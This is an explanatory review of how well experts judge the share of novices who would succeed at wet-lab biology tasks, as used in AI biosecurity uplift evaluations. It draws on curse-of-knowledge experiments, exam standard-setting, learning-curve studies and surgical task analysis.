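# How well experts judge the difficulty of biological tasks for novices

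## What experts are asked to judge and how they can be wrong

Biologists who advise on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often have to estimate how many of a hundred beginners would succeed at some laboratory task. They usually give two estimates, one for beginners who have only the internet and one for beginners who also have an AI system such as a chatbot. Companies and governments use these estimates when judging whether a new AI model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon and, if so, what safeguards the model would need.

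A novice is someone with little or no hands-on experience in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle physical biological materials. Experts may be asked to estimate the baseline rate, which is the share of novices who succeed without AI, or uplift, which is how much AI increases their success. For either estimate, an expert has to imagine how the work looks to a novice. Experts may overestimate novices because they forget how long their own skills took to learn, or they may underestimate them.

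### Who asks, and why experts had to guess

AI developers ask for these judgments because their own safety rules depend on them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the protections the company applies once a model can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The biological threshold concerns meaningful help to "novice" actors who want to create known threats, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

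Governments have also pushed for biological testing. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, says that national security concerns prompted many developers to commit to it, and cites White House documents of 2023 and 2025. Independent evaluators and forecasting groups have asked most directly how well novices would do. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts) what percentage of novices would complete three laboratory tasks, with and without AI.

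These similar-sounding questions concern different people. OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background in a relevant subject. The Active Site trial, the largest wet-lab test of novices with AI, admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The help available without AI also varies. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, before the public had capable chatbots, while most trials use the internet as it is at the time of the trial, with AI tools blocked. An estimate that is right for one comparison may be wrong for another.

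For years almost nobody counted how many novices succeed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two earlier wet-lab studies in its table, with eight and ten participants. Hong and colleagues note that most other published studies tested planning on paper or searches for information. Laboratory trials are slow and need constant supervision. One measurement takes weeks to months, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and that companies released four leading models while it ran.

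Researchers therefore used estimates instead of counts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, and 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. Trials also rely on estimates. Hong and colleagues had to assume success rates to decide how many novices to recruit, and they chose 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They had little evidence for these rates, as METR describes the unaided ability of novices as "previously a major point of disagreement".

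### Uplift and the baseline rate

If the baseline rate is *b* and novices with AI succeed at rate *a*, uplift is *a* ÷ *b* as a ratio, or *a* − *b* percentage points as a difference.

Suppose 20% of novices succeed with AI. If 15% would have succeeded without it, AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.3 and adds 5 percentage points. If only 5% would have succeeded without it, AI multiplies the rate by 4 and adds 15 points. An assessor who knows only that 20% succeeded with AI therefore cannot tell how much the AI helped.

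*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that every study include people who work without AI but keep search engines, documentation and their other usual resources. Without those resources, they would do worse than people do in practice, and the uplift would look too large. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that participants in the group without AI may use commercial AI tools after hours, which would raise the baseline and hide some of the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift" because it presupposes an improvement. When AI makes novices perform worse, uplift measured as a ratio falls below 1, and uplift measured as a difference falls below zero.

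Ratios and differences can rank the same effects in opposite order. Righetti's model of attacks by lone individuals includes the share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory. In his scenario where AI coaches people in laboratory work and planning, that share rises from about 1% to 11% among science and engineering graduates and from about 20% to 40% among people with doctorates in wet-lab biology. The graduates' gain is much larger as a ratio (elevenfold against twofold), but the doctorate holders' gain is larger as a difference (20 percentage points against 10). Neither measure accounts for the size of the groups. Righetti counts roughly 20 million such graduates and 150,000 such doctorate holders, so two million more graduates and 30,000 more doctorate holders could make a virus, before his model allows for those the authorities would catch or stop.

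A ratio is also very sensitive to its baseline. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and graders scored the plans. Plans from the group with the model Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and plans from the group without AI scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53, which is under the company's threshold of 2.8. If the group without AI had scored 22%, the same 63% would have crossed the threshold. If it had scored 36%, no result could have crossed the threshold, because 2.8 times 36% is more than 100%.

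### What each error does

If an expert estimates that 15% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, and the true figure is 5%, she will overestimate baseline risk (the danger that exists without AI) because she counts three times as many capable people as there are. She will also underestimate uplift. If a trial then finds that 20% of novices succeed with AI, she will conclude that AI makes success about 1.3 times as likely, when it actually makes success 4 times as likely.

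An expert who estimates that 5% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, when 15% would, thinks the world without AI is safer than it is. If 20% succeed with AI, the expert will also conclude that AI quadrupled the success rate, when it raised it by a third.

Which expert's advice is more cautious depends on the decision. A government considering tighter controls on laboratory materials, whatever happens with AI, errs on the safe side by listening to the first expert, while a company deciding whether its model needs safeguards does so by listening to the second. If the company listens to the first, it may release a model that quadruples novices' chances because it believes the model hardly helps.

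Those results hold when an expert estimates the baseline and a trial measures the success rate with AI. Experts often estimate both, and the error in the estimated uplift then depends largely on how they misjudge each rate. If the true rates are 5% without AI and 20% with it, an expert who doubles both would give 10% and 40%, which keeps the ratio at 4 but increases the difference from 15 points to 30. An expert who adds ten points to both would give 15% and 30%, which preserves the difference but halves the ratio. Underestimating novices can also hide uplift. An expert convinced that beginners lack the manual skill to succeed, whatever advice they get, might give 1% for both rates and conclude that AI adds nothing.

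Small errors in judging each step also compound over a series. If half of the novices who reach each of three steps complete it, 12.5% finish all three. An expert who estimates 70% for each step will expect 34% to finish, nearly three times the actual share. The same expert can also overestimate novices on one task and underestimate them on another within a single project. Hong and colleagues found that novices completed the core series of tasks much less often than the planners had assumed, but did far better than expected at keeping cells alive.

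Such figures affect forecasts of harm. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. On that assumption, the median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### Calibration and resolution

An expert whose estimates are too high overall may still know very well which tasks are hard. Psychologists distinguish between estimating the overall level correctly and knowing which tasks are harder than others. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, asked people to estimate what share of novices could answer trivia questions, and measured the estimates in two ways.

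Calibration is the average estimate minus the average true rate. It is positive when the judge overestimated novices on average and negative when the judge underestimated them. Resolution is the correlation between a judge's estimates and the true rates across all items. It is 1 when the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the true rates, and near 0 when the two are unrelated.

Here are invented figures for three laboratory tasks and two experts:

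| Task | Novices who succeed | Expert A's estimate | Expert B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Keeping cells alive | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Assembling DNA | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 33% | 53% | 33% |

Expert A ranks the tasks correctly but sets every estimate 20 points too high, so her resolution is perfect, with a correlation of 1, and her calibration is off by +20 points. Expert B's average estimate matches the true average, so his calibration is perfect, but he mistakes the hardest task for the easiest and his correlation is −0.5.

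Expert A is the better source for an evaluator who wants to know which step stops most beginners, but her estimates would be a poor baseline for measuring uplift. If 30% of novices with AI assembled the DNA, comparing that rate with her estimate of 30% would suggest no uplift, when the true success rate had tripled from 10%. If her error is as constant as in the table, a trial of any one task would reveal it, and subtracting 20 points would correct her estimates for the other two. One trial would do little to correct Expert B's estimates, because their errors vary in direction from task to task.

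Tullis and Feder expect that people can be good at one kind of accuracy and poor at the other, because they use different information for each. Resolution probably depends on comparing items with one another, while calibration depends more on features of the whole exercise, such as the type of test and how much practice people get. A biologist may therefore know which techniques her students struggle with but have little idea how many strangers would manage them in eight weeks without a teacher.

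### Tacit knowledge

Many estimates of what novices can do rest on a view about tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by practice or from one another. Second Thoughts' online essay *Tacit Knowledge* explains that AI makes a big difference when the hard part of a task is finding information, but can contribute less, at least for now, when the hard part is a physical procedure that depends on feel and years of practice. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts count tacit knowledge and uncertain biological data among the reasons credible baselines are hard to set.

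The term "tacit knowledge" covers several different things, and Revill and Jefferson, who write on biological weapons programmes, call the concept "somewhat slippery". *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, uses a common division into three kinds.

Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that experts could write down but seldom do, or that they have written down where a beginner would not find it. An example would be a laboratory worker's sense of which steps in a written protocol can be delayed. A chatbot trained on many scattered sources might supply some of this knowledge.

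Somatic tacit knowledge is physical and sensory skill, such as holding an instrument steady or seeing whether cells look healthy. A person can read a description of such a skill and still be unable to perform it, though a video may help more than text.

Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a group whose members each hold part of it and have worked out together how to combine the parts. A novice working alone has no such group, and it is less clear what an AI system could provide instead.

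Experts can overestimate beginners, particularly on tasks that require somatic (bodily) skill. Long practice makes a movement automatic, so an expert may no longer notice it as a step that anyone has to learn. This is known as an expert blind spot. Experts can also underestimate beginners by assuming that a skill that is hard to describe must be slow to learn. Jia and colleagues rank laboratory skills by how long people take to acquire them, estimating days for basic manual techniques with supervision and weeks without, weeks to months for running a whole procedure in order, and years for diagnosing failures that no document covers. They add that some of the slowest skills to learn may not be needed to produce a dangerous result.

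Specialists still disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge gives. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments relying on it may create a false sense of security, while *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments give it too little weight. Anthropic cites this disagreement as one reason it cannot readily infer from its models' test results how much the models would help a real attacker.

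## Experiments and exam data on predicting how beginners will do

Psychologists, economists and education researchers were comparing predictions about beginners with how the beginners did long before anyone asked biologists about novices with chatbots. Most found that people who know a subject overestimate how well people who don't know it will do. They call this the curse of knowledge, a term that more broadly means the tendency of people who know something to misjudge what people without that knowledge know or can do. Fewer studies found that people underestimated beginners.

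### How far knowledge pulls an estimate

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, took the term from a suggestion by Robin Hogarth and gave it a formula. They considered someone who knows everything another person knows, and something more besides. When she predicts what the other person will think, she ought to set the extra knowledge aside. They assumed that people do this only in part:

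estimate = *w* × (informed value) + (1 − *w*) × (uninformed value)

The informed value is the forecast a person would make with the extra knowledge, and the uninformed value is the forecast the less informed person actually makes. The weight *w* measures the strength of the curse of knowledge, from 0, where the better-informed person sets her extra knowledge aside completely, to 1, where she assumes everyone else has it too.

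In the experiment to measure *w*, 51 students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight companies and predicted each company's 1980 earnings per share, earning $1 for every prediction within 10% of the actual figure. Two months later, other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included. In two markets of nine people each, these students traded certificates that paid out the first group's average prediction, so to trade well they had to estimate that average despite knowing the actual earnings.

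The traders could not fully ignore the actual earnings. Prices settled between the first group's average prediction, where *w* is 0, and the actual earnings, where *w* is 1, and statistical tests ruled out both extremes. A third set of students, at the University of Chicago, knew the earnings and guessed the first group's predictions without trading. Nineteen earned money for accuracy, and another 13 earned money and also learned the right answer after every guess. Both subgroups' guesses leaned towards the actual earnings, and the feedback made no difference. The traders' bias was about half as large as these students' bias, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies.

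Two more Chicago groups guessed the first group's predictions without knowing the 1980 earnings. Their guesses varied but were not systematically too high or too low. Students could therefore judge what other students would think, but became worse at it when they learned the actual earnings.

For example, one of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned, among many other details, that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would have less effect in 1980. A reader who already knows that earnings rose by about 30 cents will notice that sentence at once and may assume that every reader would have.

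Trading probably helped because the less biased students made slightly more than their share of bids and offers, and had a fair idea that they were less biased. A survey that weights every expert's answer equally doesn't give less biased experts more influence in this way.

The formula can be applied to laboratory tasks if the expert's own success rate is used as the informed value. Suppose 60%, 30% and 10% of novices succeed at three tasks, and a biologist succeeds at each of them 90% of the time. If her *w* is 0.25, she will estimate 67.5%, 45% and 30%. She ranks the tasks correctly, but every estimate is too high, with the largest error, 20 points, on the hardest task. An evaluator who knew her *w* could correct the estimates. For the hardest task, subtracting 0.25 × 90 from 30 and dividing by 0.75 gives the true 10%. The evaluator would need a value of *w* measured on laboratory skills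 rather than one taken from guesses about company earnings.

If experts outperform novices and *w* is between 0 and 1, the formula can only produce estimates of novices' performance that are too high, so an expert who underestimates novices must be making some other mistake.

### Predicting how long beginners take

Hinds (1999), in *The curse of expertise*, studied a skill rather than knowledge of facts such as company earnings. In her first study, experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The online-training company OpenSesame describes the task as following detailed instructions to do things like save and erase a voicemail message on a mobile phone, at a time when few people owned one. Her second study varied expertise experimentally, which helps rule out the possibility that people who become experts were already poor judges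 of beginners.

In both studies, the people with more expertise made worse predictions because they expected novices to finish sooner than they did. Hinds concluded that people with an intermediate level of skill may predict more accurately than experts.

Hinds writes of experts "underestimating the difficulty novices face", and Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2007), in *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?*, likewise report that her experts systematically overestimated how quickly novices would finish. Some retellings reverse this. *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist that relays another blog, reports that experienced salespeople guessed about twice the time that novices needed, which would mean experts are too pessimistic about beginners.

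Hinds also tried to reduce the experts' underestimates. According to OpenSesame, she asked them to recall first learning the skill and gave them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither technique helped the people with more expertise. OpenSesame also reports that the experts divided the task into as many steps as the beginners did. If so, they underestimated more because they could not tell how hard each step would be to learn than because they overlooked steps, as experts often do when they describe a procedure.

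The failure of the first technique matters for biologists because thinking back to one's own training is the obvious way to answer a question about novices. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011), in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, note Hinds's explanation that experts fail to recall the difficult early period of learning. Experts who have forgotten that period cannot draw on it when a researcher asks them to. A second-year graduate student presumably remembers it better, and so might judge beginners better than the professor who runs the laboratory. Hinds's finding about intermediates is consistent with this, but it comes from a study of a few voicemail functions, which take far less training than a doctorate in biology.

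Hinds measured time, while AI developers want forecasts of the share of novices who succeed. When there is a deadline, misjudging how long novices take can also mean misjudging how many succeed. Suppose a biologist believes that every novice needs half the time they actually need. If asked how many will finish within eight weeks, she will count everyone who would actually take up to sixteen. How much this inflates her estimate depends on how many novices would take between eight and sixteen weeks. If most either finish within eight weeks or never finish, her mistake will hardly change the estimated share.

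### Losing track of what is hard

Learning something makes people worse at judging those who have not learned it. One explanation is projection, in which people start from what they know and do not adjust enough for others' ignorance. Tullis and Feder tested this against the explanation that learning destroys information a person could have used to judge difficulty.

The experiments used 40 trivia questions. A separate group of 100 students had already answered them without preparation, and the share who got a question right ranged from 2% to 89%, with an average of 44%. In the first experiment, 131 other students answered each question, saw the correct answer, and then estimated what percentage of people would know it without having studied it. They went through all 40 questions three times.

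| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimators' own correct answers | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average estimate for novices | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Calibration (points too high) | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Resolution (correlation with true difficulty) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Both kinds of accuracy got slightly worse as the students learned the answers, but most of the overestimate was already there in the first round. When their own scores doubled, the students raised their estimates for novices by only four points, so they understood that novices had not had the same practice.

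In a second experiment, the students saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. Calibration worsened from round to round for those questions and held steady for the others, while resolution worsened for both. The students still ranked questions better when they had seen the answers, with correlations about 0.1 higher, probably because an answer can contain clues, such as an obscure name, that the question is hard. Knowing a subject can therefore make someone better than an outsider at telling hard items from easy ones, even though it also raises their estimates.

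Tullis and Feder explain the loss of resolution by the two cues people use to judge how hard a question is, which are whether they could answer it themselves and how long they took. These cues are informative on a first encounter, when a student who struggles to name a river can reasonably guess that other students will struggle too. By the third round she answers nearly everything correctly in about four seconds, so she can no longer tell the hard questions from the easy ones by her own experience.

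Tullis and Feder measured how well the two cues predicted the true difficulty of the questions and, separately, how heavily each student relied on them. In the first experiment, students' reliance on their own experience fell by about 0.14 a round on the scale the study used, while the usefulness of the cues fell by about 0.10. If projection were the problem, students would have kept relying on their own experience after it had stopped being informative. Instead, they gave up on it faster than they needed to, and because they had nothing better to replace it with, their estimates became noisier.

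The last experiment, with 352 students, tested the same point more directly. Some students answered each question just before estimating how many novices would know it, which brought their own knowledge to mind. The others estimated first and answered later. Those who estimated first relied less on their own experience but ranked the questions no better, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.48 for those who answered first.

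This is decent evidence against projection as the cause of poor ranking, with two reservations. Students in both groups of that last experiment still relied too much on their own experience, so the change in procedure reduced projection without removing it. Also, students who had learned an answer a few minutes earlier in the same room could easily tell that it was special knowledge. Tullis and Feder accept that this would be harder outside the laboratory, where people have to work out which parts of their knowledge others share.

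They also accept that they cannot tell from their data why estimates drift upwards overall. Projection may well explain poor calibration even if it does not explain poor resolution. In a third experiment, the students made all their estimates without having to answer the questions first. Their accuracy stayed the same from round to round, but they still gave estimates about seven points higher for questions shown with the answer.

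The two explanations call for different remedies. An expert who projects her own experience onto novices needs to rely on it less. An expert who has lost her cues needs facts about novices, because relying less on her own experience will only make her guesses wilder.

### People who predict difficulty for a living

Unlike students estimating the difficulty of trivia questions, examiners and teachers are trained in the task and have a good deal at stake. Examiners also make almost exactly the judgment that researchers ask biologists to make.

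Many professional licensing exams set their pass marks by the Angoff method, which the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines borderline candidates, who are just competent enough to pass. For each question, every panel member estimates what share of these candidates would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages. The total is the score a borderline candidate should get, and it becomes the pass mark. On an exam with 50 questions and an average estimate of 60%, the pass mark is 30.

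Poor resolution need not distort an exam's pass mark, because the pass mark depends only on the total of the panel's estimates. If the estimates are 20 points too high on half of the questions and 20 points too low on the other half, the pass mark is still 30. Poor calibration is harmful because estimates that are 10 points too high on every question raise the pass mark to 35, so some people who should have passed fail.

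The method assumes that experts can make these estimates. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested this assumption under favourable conditions, with teachers who knew both the students and the material. They asked 26 classroom teachers to estimate how their own students would do on each question of a science test used across their school district. The teachers' estimates were more accurate for their students as a whole than for the borderline students, but not highly accurate for either. A biologist estimating what strangers could do alone has much less to go on, and she has to imagine the "novice" from a definition, as experts do with the borderline candidate.

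Teachers often err in the direction that Hinds found. Tullis and Feder cite several studies, across various ages and subjects, in which teachers overestimated what students knew. In one study that Wittwer and colleagues describe, people tutoring students in biology overestimated how complete the students' understanding was. Tutors can make this error even though they sit beside the learner and can ask questions.

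In *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino (2003) asked trainee teachers to judge how difficult students would find various algebra problems. Trainees with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve the same problems told as stories. In practice, students often do better with the stories. Someone fluent in algebra finds the equation simpler because the story has to be translated first, while a beginner can reason through the story but may not know how to read the equation. Wittwer and colleagues add that the trainees with strong mathematics overestimated how well students would do on the symbolic problems, regardless of the trainees' educational experience.

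This error is a fault in resolution, unlike the noise that Tullis and Feder measured. The trainees shared a mistaken theory, so averaging their answers would not have removed the error. Biologists could share similar theories about which parts of laboratory work trouble beginners, such as that anything requiring an understanding of molecular biology must be harder than anything done by hand.

Sadler and colleagues (2013) followed 181 middle-school science teachers and their 9,556 students through a school year and gave both the same multiple-choice questions. They also asked the teachers to predict which wrong answer students would choose most often. On questions with one very popular wrong answer, classes learned much more when the teacher could identify it than when the teacher knew only the correct answer. Knowing a subject is thus partly separate from knowing how beginners misunderstand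 it, and a panel chosen for its knowledge of virology may include few people who know much about how beginners misunderstand the subject.

### When experts expect too little

Experts sometimes underestimate laypeople. Wittwer and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Rainer Bromme and colleagues asked computer experts and laypeople to estimate how many laypeople knew various technical terms. The experts gave lower estimates than the laypeople did, especially when the researchers had led the experts to think of their knowledge as exclusive. For terms that most laypeople knew, the experts' estimates were clearly too low.

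The likely cause is that people who think of themselves as experts also think about what sets them apart, and so overestimate how much of their knowledge other people lack. A biosecurity survey may well have this effect, since it recruits respondents as experts and then asks what people without their training could do. A biologist may overestimate novices if she is thinking about how routine a technique has become for her, and underestimate them if she is thinking about how long she trained.

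Underestimating people also makes teaching less effective. Wittwer and colleagues paired 45 computer experts with 45 laypeople and had the experts explain in writing how internet technology works. The researchers first gave each expert a description of the layperson's knowledge that was either accurate or deliberately too generous or too harsh. The experts believed the descriptions and adjusted their explanations to match. Laypeople learned less when the description was wrong in either direction. Overestimated laypeople asked questions that showed they were lost, while underestimated laypeople mostly asked for information the experts had left out.

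The experts in that experiment worked from whatever description they got. Forecasting surveys that define novices differently will therefore probably get different estimates from the same panel, and each panel member will fill in for herself the details the definition leaves out.

### Learners who underrate their own progress

Beginners also misjudge how well they will do. Billeter and colleagues asked people to predict their own progress at unfamiliar manual tasks. In the first experiment, 48 people learned to trace a star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror. They predicted how many stars they would trace correctly in each of four five-minute rounds, once after reading the instructions and again after two minutes of practice. They earned money for good tracing and for accurate predictions.

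| Stars traced per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted before trying | 8.5 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| Predicted after two minutes of practice | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Actual | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 17.3 |

Before trying the task, people overestimated how well they would do in the first round and underestimated how well they would do in the last. After two minutes of practice, they underestimated their performance in every round. They expected to trace about 8 stars in the final round but traced more than 17. Their predictions improved as they gained experience and were almost exactly right just before the last round.

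Skill at such tasks tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly as a power of the amount of practice. For mirror tracing, the best-fitting curve was 6.0 × *n*^0.77, where *n* is the round number, so each doubling of practice raised output by about 70%. People seem to expect a much flatter curve.

Learners also underestimated their improvement on other tasks. Students who learned a new way of folding T-shirts needed about 145 seconds to fold two shirts in the first round and 23 seconds in the fifth. After the first round, they expected the second to take 54 seconds, and it took 43. In a test with an unfamiliar keyboard layout, one group made no prediction until they had finished a round, so they were not correcting an earlier optimistic prediction. They still underestimated the next round, expecting to type 17.9 words and typing 20.0.

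Billeter and colleagues also warned one group of shirt folders that people expect too much of themselves before they start and too little once they have started. The folders understood the warning but predicted no better than the other groups. In another mirror-tracing experiment, students received the warning just after their first practice. They raised their average prediction for the first round from 5.3 stars to 5.4, but traced 8.3.

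Their explanation also covers Hinds's experts. Early in learning, every movement takes deliberate thought, and later it becomes automatic. Beginners have trouble imagining the later stage, so they expect the task to stay as laborious as it is now, while experts have trouble remembering the early one. In a final mirror-tracing experiment, learners rated the task's difficulty at 5.7 out of 7 after their first try and expected it to fall to 5.0 by the fourth round. It fell to 4.2, so they had underestimated how much easier the task would get.

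People were predicting their own performance here, and this mistake doesn't require expertise. It could still affect experts who judge novices by how they start. A supervisor who sees a beginner fail repeatedly in the first week, and assumes this will continue, will underestimate what the beginner can do in the eighth week.

### From minutes of practice to weeks in a laboratory

Laboratory work requires novices to know things, as in the trivia experiments, and to learn manual skills, as in the mirror tracing. These researchers studied the two separately. The curse of knowledge leads experts to overestimate how well novices will do at first. If experts also underestimate how much novices improve with practice, the two errors work against each other, and these experiments don't show which would be larger after eight weeks. The answer may well depend on the length of the trial, with experts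 more likely to overestimate novices on a task they attempt once and to underestimate them on one they can practise many times.

The sizes of the errors do not apply to other tasks either. If 5% of novices succeed at a task, the 12-point overestimate found for trivia knowledge would give an estimate of 17%, more than three times the true rate.

Mirror tracing is closest to somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by doing. A person tracing a star sees at once when the pen touches the line and can start again immediately, but someone growing cells may wait days to find out that something went wrong, and may not be able to tell which step caused it. Fewer attempts and less informative failures should slow learning, so the steep curves that Billeter and colleagues recorded are a poor guide to such work. They are a better guide to the short, repetitive parts of that work,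 such as measuring liquids, where a beginner can make hundreds of attempts in a week.

Trial participants also have a schedule and staff who expect them to turn up, while a person working alone has neither and might quit in the first week. Billeter and colleagues cite a dissertation which found that buyers of new electronic devices spend an average of 20 minutes trying to make them work before giving up. In their own keyboard experiment, students valued the keyboard at $8.30 before using it and at $6.58 after one round. Learners get discouraged early, when they most underrate their progress. Experts who correctly predict how many novices would succeed in a trial could therefore overestimate how many would succeed outside one, and an AI system that kept people trying could raise their success rate without teaching them any technique.

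Tullis and Feder's explanation seems likely to apply more strongly to biologists than to their students. The students lost their cues over three rounds of practice, while a senior biologist has had decades of it. Most of the beginners she has seen were supervised students selected by a university, and she rarely sees what an unselected person does alone with the internet. Teachers and examiners can at least check their predictions when they mark the exam. Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which people made much more accurate predictions about others once they had real information about those people's experiences. For novices in a wet lab, that information has to come from trials in which they attempt the tasks.

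## Studies of what experts leave out when they describe a procedure

A biologist estimating how many beginners could do a laboratory task may go through its steps in her head, and if she misses some, she may judge the task easier than it is. Researchers have measured such omissions mainly in surgery. In a few small studies, surgeons describing a procedure left out about half of the actions and around 70% of the decisions. But an expert who leaves steps out of a description may still estimate the task's difficulty correctly.

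### How practice hides steps

Someone learning a procedure begins with instructions that she can hold in mind and repeat aloud, which psychologists call declarative knowledge. With practice she gains procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out the task, which includes judgements as well as movements. The skill becomes automatic as steps that she used to take one at a time blend together, run faster and need hardly any attention.

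Automaticity frees the expert to think about other things but makes the skill hard to describe. A driver explaining how to change gear may say only "put it into second", because she no longer notices what her feet are doing. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, argue that experts omit steps because they have lost conscious access to much of what they do.

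Experts probably omit decisions more easily than actions when they describe a procedure. An onlooker can see a surgeon's hands move but can't see her consider a risk and carry on. Problems that never happened are also easy to forget. For *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017) interviewed four transplant surgeons, who sometimes struggled to recall particular cases. The surgeons explained that operations in which their skill had prevented complications hadn't registered in their memory. A biologist may likewise forget the many times a careful habit saved her experiment.

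### Interviewing for the missing steps

Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interview methods for recovering what experts leave out when they describe a procedure. *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis* (Yates and Feldon, 2011) found more than 100 versions in earlier research, and the ways they are classified make them hard to compare.

The interview often starts with an overview. Morozova and colleagues asked each surgeon to break a liver transplant into three to six steps and point out the ones that demanded the hardest thinking. The interviewer then asks for details. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) interviewed six trauma surgeons for *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* about an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. They asked what the operation was for, what equipment it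 needed, and when a surgeon should and shouldn't perform it. They also asked about each action and decision, when to choose each alternative, and the standards for success. Asking about alternatives is useful because an expert who makes the right choice out of habit may not notice that she made a choice.

Some interviewers give the expert something to react to. Sullivan and colleagues reviewed films of their surgeons at work and asked each surgeon what they had been thinking. Others use a simulated case, but Morozova and colleagues dropped this stage because the surgeons had too little time.

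After the interviews, the analyst writes up each expert's account as a list of steps and the expert corrects it. Campbell and colleagues merged the six corrected lists into one and sent it to all six surgeons for further changes. They used the final list to make a checklist for scoring learners, a script for the instructor and a practice aid for students.

Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that each hour of expertise an analyst captures takes 30 to 35 hours of work. This helps explain why researchers usually interview only a few experts.

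### What surgeons left out

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons to describe an emergency shunt procedure, which reroutes blood. Four described it from memory, and five with visual aids and surgical instruments available. The researchers interviewed the tenth, chosen at random, using cognitive task analysis, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting protocol.

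The full interview produced a more accurate and complete description than the unaided accounts, which left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Heavy use of the aids and instruments made surgeons' accounts more complete. But only one surgeon had the full interview, so some of its advantage may have come from that surgeon being unusually good at explaining things.

Sullivan and colleagues studied teaching instead of recall. They filmed three colorectal surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, showing trainees how to do a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, then scored the films against a list of 26 steps and 16 decisions. The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps, explained how to do 50% of them and described 43% of the decisions.

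*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (Sullivan et al., 2014) describes a later experiment with the airway operation. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and then interviewed them. Interviews with three other surgeons helped produce a full list of 46 items: 27 actions, 5 decisions and 14 pieces of clinical knowledge.

| Average share missing from filmed teaching | Sullivan and colleagues (2008), colonoscopy | Sullivan and colleagues (2014), airway operation |
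|---|---|---|
| Experts filmed | 3 | 3 |
| Actions not mentioned | 48% | 51% |
| Actions with no explanation of how to do them | 65% | 87% |
| Decisions not mentioned | 65% | 73% |
| Clinical knowledge not mentioned | not scored | 71% |

The experts were much better at saying what to do than how to do it. A beginner with such an account would know, for example, to make a cut at a certain point, but not how to hold the tissue while cutting.

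In the 2014 experiment, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 items when they spoke freely and 31 once the interviewer prompted them. Even with prompting, they missed about a third of the list, so an evaluator who wants a complete account of a procedure needs several experts as well as good questions.

These percentages are rough. The 73% for decisions comes from three people who each had five decisions to mention. The research teams also overlapped, and both sets of filmed surgeons worked at the University of Southern California.

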